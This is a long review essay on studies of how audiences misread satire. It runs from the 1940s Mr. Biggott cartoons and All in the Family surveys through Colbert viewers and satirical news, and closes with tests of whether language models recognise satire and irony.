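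Almost two-thirds of the men therefore misunderstood the cartoons, but only the boomerang group inverted their values. A man who noticed nothing about prejudice would have recorded no view of it. Not everyone who inverted the message liked it. One openly prejudiced man complained that the cartoons were no joke and that their makers wanted to "get people prejudiced". Another, who did not seem to mind, thought they would make people feel freer to speak against the Jews.

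The clues were weak. Only a handful of men noticed the name "Mr. Biggott", and most of those did not connect it with bigotry. People mistook the cobweb for a veil, a flycatcher, a backscratcher, the Stars and Stripes or Mr. Biggott's thoughts oozing out. The only other clue was what he said, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the cartoons with the most plausible and familiar situations.

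Education made some difference to who understood, but Kendall and Wolf found that it mattered less than whether a man was prejudiced himself and whether he was already concerned about prejudice as a social problem.

| The men's attitudes | Understood | Misunderstood | Share who understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced and unconcerned | 21 | 68 | 24% |
| Prejudiced but concerned, or unprejudiced but unconcerned | 28 | 31 | 47% |
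| Unprejudiced and concerned | 8 | 3 | 73% |

Both relationships held when the researchers allowed for education. They fit the Bayesian account of prior belief, in which a reader who finds nothing odd in an opinion gets no clue that it is ironic. The 73% figure is very rough, however, because it comes from eleven men. The measure of concern is also doubtful. Kendall and Wolf judged concern partly by whether a man spontaneously condemned behaviour like Mr. Biggott's during the interview, and a man who had understood the cartoons was more likely to do that.

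### How prejudiced readers avoided the point

Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda, who worked for the Committee, had already written about prejudiced readers in *The Evasion of Propaganda* (1947). They drew on the Columbia interviews and the Committee's own research, so their article and the 1949 chapter overlap and should not count as independent findings.

Johnson's (1976) master's thesis on *All in the Family*, *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire*, lists the evasions that Cooper and Jahoda described. Prejudiced people avoided the identification that the cartoonist intended, treated the message as invalid, changed its frame of reference, or did not understand it. Unlike those who did not understand the message, people who dismiss it as invalid have usually recognised the satire and simply disagree with it.

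Kendall and Wolf arranged the evasions into a sequence:

1. The prejudiced reader identifies with Mr. Biggott.
2. For a moment he sees that the artist is ridiculing people like himself. When an interviewer asked one man what the artist was doing, he answered, "Trying to make a chump out of me maybe."
3. He looks for a way out, and finds it by magnifying some flaw in Mr. Biggott until the two of them no longer seem alike. Some men made him stupid or socially inferior, and others decided that he was a foreigner or a Jew.
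4. This absorbs the reader so completely that he loses hold of what he had understood. Kendall and Wolf called this last step "derailment".

The 21 men who were prejudiced and unconcerned but still understood the cartoons are probably the most instructive. Some were not ashamed of their prejudices and so had no reason to avoid the cartoons' point. One of them, who divided people into "the quality and the equality", saw that the cartoons were about bigots and remarked, "maybe I'm a bigot". Another blamed his upbringing. A third admitted to using a slur for Jews, said that everybody did, and thought the cartoons were a useful reminder.

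Other men distanced themselves from Mr. Biggott more easily. One man of Irish descent sided with him until he read the name Kelly on the list of disgraceful heroes. He swore, and from then on he readily saw that the artist was mocking bigotry. Several youths enjoyed the mockery because Mr. Biggott reminded them of their fathers. All these men recognised the satire and identified its target, although they expressed prejudices in the same interviews.

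The evidence for this sequence is mostly qualitative. The percentages are counts, but they depend on how the researchers classified long conversations, and nobody could directly observe a moment of understanding. Kendall and Wolf judged whether a man felt secure in his prejudices by signs such as whether he blushed or took back what he had said. Their comparison also rests on few cases, since they classed seven of the 21 men (a third) as secure, against 18% of the 68 whose understanding was derailed.

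Kendall and Wolf also tried to explain one man who didn't fit their theory. He praised Jews constantly and condemned discrimination, but still thought that "some crackpot" had drawn the cartoons to insult different races. They suspected him of hidden antisemitism, partly because he had called a Jewish doctor he admired "a white man". They admitted that this idea was only suggestive, and they may have been right, but a theory is hard to test if researchers can reclassify the people who don't fit it.

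The Bureau also showed the three cartoons to 692 women in Decatur, Illinois, this time with a questionnaire. Giner-Monfort, who examined the unpublished reports, says the researchers scored each woman on four points: what kind of man Mr. Biggott was, which public figures shared his opinions, whether the cartoons were about prejudice, and what the artist was trying to do. Of the women, 5% got all four right and 32% got none right.

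Yet most of the women described Mr. Biggott unfavourably, and about 62% said his views were like Hitler's. Just after the war, a woman who said this presumably disagreed with him, whatever she thought the artist wanted. Agreement with him was therefore fairly rare, though full understanding was rarer still by the researchers' scoring.

The 5% figure probably exaggerates the confusion. One question required women to know the opinions of certain American public figures, and many did not. Kendall and a colleague, Marion Strauss, compared the two studies and also noticed that people tend to learn how to read a cartoon while talking about it in a long interview. The gap between 36% and 5% may come more from the methods than from any difference between New York men and Decatur women.

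Kendall and Wolf advised the Committee to make the satire easier to recognise and to add a character who would stand for tolerance.

### *All in the Family*

In *All in the Family*, which CBS began broadcasting in January 1971, Archie Bunker is a loading-dock worker who uses slurs for black people, Puerto Ricans, Jews and the Irish. Mike Stivic, the liberal husband of Archie's daughter Gloria, lives in Archie's house and argues with him about almost everything. Archie's wife, Edith, usually agrees with him to his face.

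Norman Lear, the producer, believed that viewers would see how stupid Archie's opinions were. Lear's defence, as Raney (1981) summarises it in *Normalization of the Bigot*, was that bringing bigotry into the open and making fun of it would relieve tension and give viewers insight that would eventually reduce their own prejudices. Carroll O'Connor, who played Archie, said that most of his fan mail came from people who understood the satire and liked it. In 1972 the Los Angeles chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People gave the programme an award for promoting racial harmony.

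The novelist Laura Hobson replied that a bigot could not be lovable, and other critics thought Archie's charm would make his opinions respectable. The sociologist Charles Moskos called the programme a cheap way for tolerant liberals to escape their own prejudices "while the bigots get their views reinforced", the opposite of the effect Lear predicted it would have on bigots.

It was not always clear why people liked Archie. Von Hodenberg's *Negotiating the Sixties* describes ten-year-old twins who wore "Archie Bunker for President" T-shirts into a diner in Ogden, Utah, in 1972. The manager found the shirts unpatriotic and offensive and refused to serve the family. The slogan could have been a tribute to Archie or a joke about him.

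CBS had telephoned viewers in the weeks after the first episode. Johnson reports that most of them, including viewers from ethnic minorities, enjoyed the programme and took no offence. The network took this as a sign that they understood the satire. But people can enjoy a comedy because it mocks a bigot or because it lets him speak, so the survey could not show whether viewers recognised the satire, knew its target or agreed with Archie.

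### Vidmar and Rokeach's survey

The social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach ran a more thorough survey in 1972 and published it in 1974. They reasoned that if many viewers missed the satire, regular viewers would be more prejudiced than other people, admire Archie more than Mike, and excuse Archie's slurs.

According to Johnson, the American sample consisted of 237 white high-school students, aged 14 to 18, from a small Midwestern town. Two-thirds were boys, and all volunteered to fill in an anonymous questionnaire during study periods. For the Canadian sample, the researchers drew the names of 168 adults at random from voting records. Of these, 130 agreed to an interview, about half in person and the rest by telephone. Two-thirds of the 130 were women.

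Both groups answered eleven questions about the programme and six about their attitudes to ethnic groups. For the Canadians, Vidmar and Rokeach changed two of the six to be about Canadian Indians and French Canadians instead of black people. They then split respondents at the median on these six questions and called the upper half "high prejudice". The label is relative, so somebody in the upper half of a tolerant group might not be very prejudiced.

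| What the question was about | What the answer measures | American teenagers | Canadian adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the programme is funny or enjoyable | Enjoyment only | Little difference | Little difference |
| Whether they admire Archie more than Mike | Admiration, which may or may not mean agreement | High-prejudice viewers more often preferred Archie | The same |
| Whether Archie wins in the end | Targeting, but only indirectly | High-prejudice viewers more often saw him win | The same |
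| Which man makes more sense | Agreement | High-prejudice viewers more often chose Archie | No significant difference |
| Whether Archie's slurs are acceptable | Agreement | No significant difference | High-prejudice viewers more often condoned them |
| Whether the programme pokes fun at Archie | Targeting | No significant difference reported | Low-prejudice viewers more often said yes |
| How often they watch | Exposure | High-prejudice viewers watched more | No significant difference reported |

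Johnson reports which differences were significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but not how large they were. A significant difference can still be small. He also reports that most viewers of every kind, including the more prejudiced, thought Mike made more sense than Archie.

Vidmar and Rokeach concluded that prejudiced viewers misunderstood the satire, thinking Archie was "telling it like it is", and then became regular viewers because the programme appeared to support their beliefs. The survey only weakly supports the claim that they misunderstood. Most of the differences between the more and less prejudiced halves of the sample concern admiration or agreement, which are compatible with understanding the satire. The two groups differed on the most direct question about the satire's target only in Canada.

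Viewers could admire Archie for qualities that a bigot can have, without agreeing with him about race. Raney quotes Vidmar and Rokeach's finding that people who liked him called him honest, hard-working and down-to-earth, and thought it kind of him to let his daughter and son-in-law live in his house.

Some later retellings overstate the result. According to Longreads, "most bigoted viewers didn't perceive the program as satirical". A difference between the two halves of a sample does not show what most people in either half thought. When asked which man made more sense, most of the prejudiced viewers sided with Mike.

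### Surveys that found other patterns

John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht surveyed 118 white and 71 black adults in a Southern city in 1973 and published their results in 1976. According to Johnson's summary, the more prejudiced white viewers liked Archie more, agreed with him more and more often accepted his views on race as valid. This resembles Vidmar and Rokeach's result, but neither white nor black people's racial attitudes were strongly related to how often they watched the programme or how much they enjoyed it.

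The more prejudiced white people were also more likely to think the programme would harm race relations. This is a little surprising if they took it as support for their opinions, though they may have disliked seeing those opinions mocked, or thought that airing them would cause trouble. Among black viewers, prejudice was unrelated to what they thought of Archie. Those who enjoyed the programme most disagreed with him more and expected it to improve race relations.

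Many of Brigham and Giesbrecht's participants were students or members of clubs and a church group, so they may not have been typical of the city. A repeat survey in 1975 gave similar results. Unsurprisingly, prejudiced white viewers agreed with Archie more, but the findings don't show whether those viewers realized the show was mocking him.

Stuart Surlin separated liking from agreement more clearly. In 1972 he interviewed 265 adults in Athens, Georgia, who watched the programme, and measured how dogmatic they were. Dogmatism here means closed-mindedness, especially difficulty judging a statement apart from the person who makes it. Highly dogmatic viewers tended to like Archie and agree with him, while less dogmatic viewers could like him and still disagree, roughly as Lear hoped audiences would. Surlin and Eugene Tate found much the same in Saskatoon, Canada, the following year.

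Johnson's own survey found no such pattern. In May 1976 he gave a questionnaire to 92 students at a private school in Dallas, and 90 of them completed the dogmatism scale. He was mainly interested in the 33 Jewish students, because Archie often insulted Jews. He expected dogmatism to predict how often they watched, whether they liked Archie, whether they saw him as the main object of fun and whether they thought his frank use of slurs was helpful. The data supported none of these predictions. Across all the students and all the questions he made about forty comparisons, and only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or so expected by chance alone.

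This is weak evidence that dogmatism makes no difference. With 33 students, Johnson could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the programme had been on the air for five years by then. The thesis is also inconsistent about the scoring, with high scores meaning open-mindedness in one chapter and dogmatism in another.

The students' plain answers are more useful than the comparisons. Johnson reused several of Vidmar and Rokeach's questions, and the results suggest that the questions do not measure targeting very well:

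| Question | Students' answers |
|---|---|
| Who usually makes better sense? | Mike 84, Archie 5 |
| Do you agree with Archie? | Agree 7, neither 26, disagree 55 |
| Do you like Archie? | Like 41, neither 36, dislike 13 |
| Does Archie usually win or lose? | Lose 61, win 22 |
| Whom does the programme make the most fun of? | Edith 47, Archie 34, Mike 8 |
| Who is the butt of the most jokes? | Mike 49, Edith 21, Archie 17 |

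Nearly all the students thought Mike made better sense, yet most did not name Archie as the character the programme made the most fun of. It seems more likely that they took the question literally than that they missed the target of the satire. Archie insults his wife and son-in-law in episode after episode, so they are the butt of many jokes, even though the satire is aimed at Archie.

The question about winning has a similar fault. Raney, who plainly regarded Archie as a bigot, wrote that Archie always wins the argument, or believes he has, because of his authority in the family. A viewer who answered "wins" might have meant only that. People who understood the satire may therefore have given the same answers to Vidmar and Rokeach's two questions about targeting as people who didn't.

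### What the surveys could not settle

A prejudiced viewer who admires Archie may think that the writers admire him too, or he may know that they are laughing at Archie and think they are wrong. The New Yorker who called himself a bigot after reading the Mr. Biggott cartoons shows that the second reaction happens. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask the same viewers what they believe and what they think the writers believe, then count how many of those who agree with Archie expect the writers to agree too. Kendall and Wolf came closest, because they asked each man what the artist was trying to do and separately assessed his prejudices.

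The surveys also do not show how watching the programme affected viewers. Vidmar and Rokeach found that more prejudiced American teenagers watched it more often. These teenagers may have liked hearing Archie's opinions, watching him may have made them more prejudiced, or their parents may have both chosen the programme and passed on the prejudice. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Brigham and Giesbrecht, moreover, found no strong relationship between prejudice and watching the programme.

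Wilhoit and de Bock's *Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976) used a design better suited to such questions. It studied a national sample of 503 Dutch people aged 15 and over across eight broadcasts. It measured ethnocentrism, intolerance of other ways of life and authoritarian views about parents, and treated what people watched, perceived and remembered as separate matters. The researchers also asked whether the Dutch thought the programme was only about America. That question extends the idea of targeting, since a viewer can see that Archie is ridiculous and still assume that the satire is not about people at home.

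Following the same people over time helps a researcher see whether an attitude came before or after a change in viewing. To isolate the programme's effect, the researcher would also need a similar group who did not watch it. Raney thought the evidence pointed towards reinforcement of prejudice, but most of it concerned who liked Archie, not how viewers had changed. She also cited a study by Meyer in which seeing a single episode did not lead children to imitate it. As she noted, only a longer study could determine whether viewers learn bigotry from Archie. Lear's prediction that laughing at Archie would gradually reduce prejudice needs the same kind of test.

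## Studies of audiences for political satire and satirical news

From 2005 to 2014 the American comedian Stephen Colbert hosted *The Colbert Report* in the character of a vain right-wing pundit who shared his name. He stayed in character even as a guest on other programmes, so his audience had less help in working out what he believed than viewers of *All in the Family*, who knew that an actor was playing Archie Bunker and heard Archie's son-in-law argue with him. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, investigated whether viewers' own politics influenced what they thought Colbert believed.

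### One clip and 332 students

The 332 participants were students in communication courses at a large university in the American Midwest, who answered an online survey for extra credit. They rated their politics on a seven-point scale from very liberal (1) to very conservative (7), and averaged 3.68, slightly left of centre. In the survey, 46% said they watched the programme regularly, and another 9% said they almost always watched it.

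All the participants saw the same three-minute clip of Colbert interviewing Amy Goodman, the liberal host of the news programme *Democracy Now!*, about the Iraq War. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and announces that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. When Goodman cites interviews in which most American troops and veterans favoured withdrawal, he calls her sample unscientific. He also defends embedded journalists, who travel with military units, arguing that they know more about the situation in the combat zone.

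The students then rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements about the clip: that Colbert meant what he said about liberal groups, that he only pretended to be joking and really thought liberals were wrong, and that he was using satire and was not serious at all. The researchers reversed the third statement's scores before combining all three into an index. The students also answered questions about Colbert's personal politics and whether he was funny.

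LaMarre and colleagues used regression to analyse the answers. Each coefficient is the estimated rise in a rating for one step towards the conservative end of the scale, after controlling for age, sex, race, income, party and previous viewing.

| What the students judged | Coefficient for conservatism | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbert means what he says about liberals | 0.377 | 0.077 | Yes |
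| Colbert personally dislikes liberalism | 0.246 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Colbert is socially conservative | 0.119 | 0.043 | Yes |
| Colbert is a Republican | 0.089 in the text, 0.113 in the table | 0.047 in the text, 0.044 in the table | Borderline |
| Colbert was funny | 0.017 | 0.044 | No |

More conservative students were more likely to think Colbert meant what he said. Ideology explained 6.3% of the variation in the index, on top of the 16.8% explained by the other factors. Ideology made almost no difference to how funny the students found him. Their average rating was 2.89, slightly below neutral.

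Judging by the size of the coefficients, the researchers seem to have added the three ratings into an index from 3 to 15. If so, the predicted gap between a very liberal and a very conservative student is about 2.3 points out of a possible 12. That is a real difference in emphasis, but it is much too small to mean that one side understood the joke and the other missed it.

### Why deadpan might leave viewers to their own opinions

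LaMarre and colleagues compare Colbert with Jon Stewart, who hosted *The Daily Show*. Stewart comments on his own material, moves in and out of character and laughs at himself, which shows viewers how to interpret his jokes. Colbert's deadpan delivery lacks these cues, so viewers have to decide both what a joke means and whether he is sincere, relying mainly on their own opinions.

The researchers expected viewers to use those opinions in a self-serving way. They cite a 2006 experiment by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, who showed people a figure that could be read as either the letter B or the number 13. People tended to see whichever would bring them a reward, apparently without noticing the other reading. Similarly, a conservative who wants a popular comedian on his side might hear Colbert as agreeing with him.

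Colbert's 2007 interview with the news anchor Anderson Cooper illustrates the difficulty. Colbert asked what was wrong with the ice melting, since Greenland might then actually turn green. Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, had already made much the same argument in earnest, just as sincere people were already using the language of Defoe's pamphlet.

Besides wishful thinking, viewers' past experience is a possible explanation. Under the Bayesian model of irony, a viewer who often hears such opinions from people who mean them has good reason to start with a higher probability that Colbert means them too. LaMarre and colleagues measured the students' ideology but not what they wished Colbert believed or how often they met sincere pundits, so they could not separate the two explanations. They also did not show anyone a clip of Stewart, the obvious way to test whether deadpan makes the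 difference.

### Weaknesses in the Colbert study

LaMarre and colleagues say their data came from an experiment, but they did not assign students to different conditions. Everyone watched the same clip, so the study was a survey that included a video. This matters most for their claim that Colbert's satire polarises its audience, which they could not test without a comparison group.

A single clip is also limited evidence about a programme that ran for years. In this one, Colbert insults a liberal to her face, which may have made liberals look more like the target than usual.

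The difference between men and women deserves as much attention as the political one. Men scored 1.6 points lower than women on the index, a gap equal to about four steps on the ideology scale. A journalist could have used the same evidence to report that women do not understand Colbert. LaMarre and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The result for the party students thought Colbert belonged to is too uncertain to use. The article reports a probability of 0.06 that chance alone would produce a result this large. The coefficient and standard error in its text fit that probability, but those in its table would give about 0.01, so one pair is presumably a mistake. The researchers thought a larger sample would have made the result significant, which is possible but untested. Their regressions include 297 students, not 332.

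LaMarre and colleagues also looked at opinions about embedded journalists. Students who thought Colbert favoured embedding tended to favour it themselves, and once the analysis controlled for this, ideology no longer predicted their opinion. The researchers take this to mean that viewers' beliefs about Colbert affect their own attitudes, although they call the analysis cursory. It is equally possible that students who already liked embedding assumed Colbert agreed with them, in which case they learned nothing from him.

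### What conservatives thought Colbert was doing

The press quickly simplified the study. The New Republic's *Colbert In 2012!* introduced the study's abstract as "Scientific proof that it is no longer possible to satirize the GOP". LaMarre objected to this kind of report in a 2009 radio interview published by WNYC Studios. She said that conservatives understand that the programme is satire, and even that Colbert is parodying a conservative, but believe that his real target is liberal thinking.

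The interviewer gave the example of a National Organization for Marriage advertisement about a gathering storm of gay marriage, which Colbert parodied with one about "a giant, gay storm". The organisation's president, Maggie Gallagher, responded, perhaps jokingly, that she had always thought Colbert was a double agent, "pretending to pretend to be a conservative" to fool Hollywood, and that now she was sure.

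LaMarre's account is plausible, but it goes further than her data. None of the three statements in the index was about whom Colbert was ridiculing. The one about pretending to joke comes closest, but a student could agree with it and still think Colbert was laughing at both sides. The analysis also compares more conservative students with less conservative ones, so it cannot show what most conservatives believed.

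An earlier experiment by Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris, published in 2008, suggested that Colbert's jokes might backfire. According to The New Republic's *Watching Colbert Makes People More Conservative*, they divided more than 800 college students into three groups. LaMarre (2013), in *When Parody and Reality Collide*, reports that students who watched Colbert came away with a more favourable view of President George W. Bush and of Republicans in Congress. Baumgartner and Morris thought young viewers might have been confused about his message. A change of attitude is only indirect evidence of confusion, since viewers can also grow fonder of a politician because they think the mockery is unfair.

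LaMarre's 2013 article reports an experiment about Colbert's super PAC, a real political fund that he set up to ridicule the rules on election spending. She recruited 112 registered voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a segment from Colbert's own show, another watched him give an interview in character on the news programme *Morning Joe*, and the third watched nothing.

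Both groups of viewers mostly understood that Colbert supported reform. Viewers of his own show agreed more strongly that he found the rules absurd (4.49 on a five-point scale) than viewers of his appearance on *Morning Joe* (3.88). This fits the idea that satire is harder to interpret away from its usual setting, but the clips also differed in other ways. On his own show, Colbert appeared with Jon Stewart and a lawyer who explained the law accurately, which gave viewers the kind of outside help that the Goodman clip lacked.

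Knowledge of campaign finance predicted what people took Colbert's target or message to be, but political ideology did not. This is weak evidence against a general rule that conservatives misread Colbert. The sample was so small that LaMarre could have missed a moderate effect of ideology, and spending rules are a less partisan target than a liberal journalist. She also tested people's knowledge after the clip, so viewers who paid more attention may have both learned the rules and understood the joke.

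### How many people believe satirical news

Satirical news articles lack the laughter and facial expressions that signal irony on television, and many people see only the headline. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) reports results from an online game in which players judged how serious headlines were. Players consistently took 8% of the satirical headlines for serious, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade", and 10% of the serious headlines for satire, including one about nostalgic drinkers welcoming back a brand of beer. The two errors were about equally common, but people playing a game about satire are looking for it, so they probably miss less and imagine more than they would in everyday reading.

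Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, measured how many Americans believe claims that began as satire. The polling company YouGov questioned a panel of Americans every two weeks for six months in 2019. Before each round, the researchers identified the false political stories with the most likes, comments and shares on Facebook, and rewrote the main claim of each as a plain statement. Participants rated each statement from definitely false to definitely true without seeing where it came from.

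Of the 120 falsehoods, 48 came from satirical sites such as The Onion and The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian site. The team reported in a separate account, Ohio State University's *Too many people think satirical news is real*, that Babylon Bee stories were among the most shared false content in almost every round. The final analysis covered 480 Democrats and Republicans who had answered all the relevant questions.

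On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", against 9% for falsehoods from other sources. Individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%. Some of these answers were probably insincere, because a few respondents in any survey will endorse whatever makes their party look good. To estimate how many, the researchers used another survey, in which about 4% of respondents answered "definitely true" to falsehoods the researchers had just made up. Subtracting that figure leaves roughly 3% for satire and 5% for the other falsehoods.

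Even these low rates do not directly measure how often people misread satire. Poulsen and colleagues did not show participants any satirical articles, so someone who believed a claim might have heard it from a friend or guessed. LaMarre and colleagues had raised a related possibility, that people remember a satirical statement after forgetting who made it and that it was a joke. Rewording the claims plainly also removed the humour, which probably made them easier to believe. Many participants had presumably never seen the original stories, so the survey cannot show what share of a satirical article's readers take it literally.

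Three of the claims show how belief varied by party:

| The claim, in brief | Satirical source | Democrats who said "definitely true" | Republicans who said "definitely true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Ilhan Omar said that being Jewish is an inherently hostile act | The Babylon Bee | 6.9% | 20.2% |
| A 12-year-old abuse victim in Alabama, after the state restricted abortion, said she was too busy to be a mother | The Onion | 9.1% | 6.4% |
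| An Alabama state senator proposed compulsory vasectomies for unmarried men | Alternatively Facts | 7.4% | 5.9% |

Readers who believe the first claim are wrong about Omar, a Democrat and frequent critic of Israel, but they still get the Bee's opinion of her about right. Similarly, someone who thinks the girl in The Onion's story exists will probably conclude that forcing a child to become a mother is cruel, which is the article's point. Both stories invent facts and leave the reader to condemn them, so readers who take them literally are misinformed but don't get the satirist's values backwards. That mistake is more likely when the satirist speaks approvingly in the voice of his target, as Swift and Colbert do. Surveys of belief in satirical news are therefore a poor guide to how often readers get a satirist's values backwards.

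Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people see what they want to see. Participants were generally more willing to believe falsehoods that helped their own party, but for claims that came from satire this tendency disappeared and if anything reversed. Poulsen and colleagues speculate that people find jokes about the other party funnier and so dismiss them more easily as jokes. That could only explain the result for people who had seen the original satire or suspected there was one, because the statements in the survey were not funny.

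People were also more likely to believe stories with more activity on Facebook, and this link was stronger for satire. It is unclear from the survey whether widespread sharing makes a satirical claim seem credible or people share stories they already find believable.

### What labels can do

R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen tested the obvious remedy of telling readers that a post is a joke. Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) reports that, in their two studies, people were more likely to see an inaccurate Facebook post as false when a label identified it as humour than when a label said that fact-checkers had disputed it. According to the article's subtitle, humour labels also outperformed warnings from other users. The humour labels were "self-identified", meaning that they reported the publisher's own description of its work.

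The difference makes sense because, as Poulsen and colleagues point out, corrections work better when they address the cause of a mistake. A fact-checker's warning shows that somebody disputes the claim, and a partisan may wonder about the fact-checker's motives. A humour label explains why a publisher would print something untrue, and readers can accept this without conceding anything to the other party.

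Garrett and Poulsen found that labels of this kind help people judge whether a post is false. Such a label should help with a story about roundabouts in Cwmbran or the nutritional value of rocks. It would help the conservative viewers LaMarre described much less, because they already knew that Colbert was a comedian and the label would not tell them whom he was joking about.

Readers who know that a text is satire may still disagree with experts about its target. For *Peeling The Onion* (2026), researchers gave 399 American adults two articles each from The Onion about class and wealth, with the newspaper's logo and layout intact. They had classified each article as mocking either individuals or institutions, and randomly assigned each reader to one kind. Readers overwhelmingly said that the articles mocked an institution or social system, except when an article named someone such as Jeff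 Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The disagreement is mild, and the readers may have been right, since an article about one rich man can mock the system that made him rich.

The same readers' ratings are indirect evidence that they knew which side The Onion was on. People who thought income inequality was fair tended to rate the articles lower, as one would expect if they felt the jokes were at their expense. By contrast, conservative students had found Colbert about as funny as liberal students did. The difference might come from the subject, the format or the sample, 61% of whom called themselves liberal, but it is also consistent with The Onion's target being easier to identify than Colbert's.

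Labels may also have unwanted effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made people less likely to think AI-generated images were authentic, as intended, but also reduced their belief in the accompanying posts. A satire label might similarly lead readers to dismiss true statements along with the joke. For example, Swift's description of begging mothers in Dublin was accurate, but a reader who treated the entire pamphlet as a joke would dismiss that description too.

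### Whether liberals and conservatives misread alike

The Colbert study used a liberal comedian playing a conservative and did not test the reverse. LaMarre told WNYC that she had not found a conservative equivalent. Right-wing hosts such as Limbaugh and Glenn Beck used satire, but their audiences already knew what they believed. Testing the reverse needed somebody who stayed in character and whose real views stayed unclear off camera as well.

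The Babylon Bee, which began in 2016, has since published plenty of conservative satire. Skalicky, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Satire, honey and tears*, compared 8,983 of its articles with 4,737 from The Onion and found that the two sites were similar in form but differed in content. The Bee set a larger share of its American stories in Washington and in California, which conservatives often treat as a warning about liberal government. If readers recognised satire mainly by its form, they would probably fail to recognise it at similar rates on both sites. Skalicky and colleagues studied only the texts, though, so their results don't show whether readers rely mainly on form.

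Jody Baumgartner, who co-authored the 2008 Colbert experiment, has also studied how young adults respond to Babylon Bee videos. East Carolina University's *New Article by Dr. Baumgartner* (2026) reports that conservatives and Republicans appreciated the videos more, but watching them did not move viewers' opinions to the right, as Baumgartner had expected. Colbert's parody of a conservative had apparently made students warmer towards Republicans, so the Bee's jokes about liberals might also have confused some viewers. These results do not show whether they did, because appreciation and political opinion are not measures of what viewers thought the jokes meant.

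The 2019 panel offers the best comparison of the parties. Republicans believed more falsehoods than Democrats overall, but the gap was much smaller for claims from satire. It was about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, against 0.3 for other falsehoods, according to a rough calculation from the coefficients that Poulsen and colleagues report. The satirical claims were fairly evenly divided between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans, whereas about half of the other falsehoods favoured Republicans and only 15% favoured Democrats. The researchers allowed for this difference in their analysis.

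Findings about ordinary news may not apply to satire, since a reader can judge news accurately and still miss a joke. In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) asked 1,393 Americans to judge a random sample of 80 news items. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true items from false ones, but their judgements depended less on whether an item suited their politics. If the same pattern held for satire, conservatives might miss more of it overall, while liberals might be more prone to misread it in their own favour.

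On present evidence, the two political sides seem fairly similar in how readily they believe claims from satirical news, but it is unknown whether they are equally likely to mistake a satirist's target. To find out, researchers would need to show both groups deadpan satire from each side and ask whom each piece mocks.

*All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled* (Hellmann, 2025) takes its title from a Bee headline that would suit such a test. Hellmann analysed the Bee's articles on climate change and found that they mostly attack politicians, activists and scientists, and seldom the scientific evidence. The headline presumably mocks people who say that climate science is settled. A liberal who saw it without the Bee's name might think it mocked people who refuse to accept the science, making the same mistake as a conservative who thought Colbert was on his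 side.

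## Tests of whether language models recognise satire and irony

Google's AI Overviews repeated The Onion's joke about eating rocks, but a single error does not show how often language models misread satire. Researchers measure that by giving a model many texts and comparing its answers with a key. The easiest tests require the model only to classify a text as satirical or not. Harder ones require it to identify what the text mocks, what its author believes, or how the difference between that belief and the literal wording produces the satire. A model may pass an easy test and fail a harder one, much as some of Colbert's viewers apparently knew that he was joking but mistook his target. Anyone learning values from a text most needs to know what the author believes, because knowing that the text is satire is not enough to tell which view the author endorses.

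Early tests used very short stories. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and colleagues found that the largest language models of the time handled many kinds of indirect speech well but had more trouble with irony and humour. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did well on short stories that end in an ironic remark. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) cites another test in which GPT-4 beat people, but cautions that the test's tightly controlled dialogues may not resemble ordinary language. Researchers have since moved on to social media posts, whole news articles and single sentences. Cheap models now label some of these almost perfectly, but in October 2026 GPT-6 models still did poorly on others.

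### Labelling a text as satire

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained small language models to tell satire from fake news using the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts. The best model was correct 87.6% of the time. Exactly half the posts were satire, so a program that always gave the same answer would have been correct 50% of the time.

Accuracy is a poor measure when satire is rare, as it is in most collections of text. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, tested a classifier on 11,892 ordinary German news articles and 882 satirical ones. A program that called every article ordinary would have been right 93% of the time without finding a single piece of satire. Researchers therefore use three other measures:

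- *Precision* is the share of the texts a model calls satirical that really are satirical. It falls when the model imagines irony.
- *Recall* is the share of the satirical texts that the model finds. It falls when the model misses irony.
- *F1* combines the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 for satirical texts and the F1 for ordinary ones, so both kinds count equally even when one is rarer. The program that called all of Stöckl's articles ordinary would have an F1 of 96% on ordinary articles and 0% on satire, for a macro-F1 of 48%.

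Macro-F1 also helps reveal when a model labels almost everything ironic. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a GPT model and a Gemini model on tweets. With a basic prompt, the Gemini model correctly identified 99% of the ironic tweets but only 6% of the sincere ones. Its accuracy was 54% and its macro-F1 41%, against 74% and 73% for the GPT model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving worked examples raised the share of sincere tweets that the Gemini model identified to 37%, but lowered the GPT model's share from 67% to 47%.

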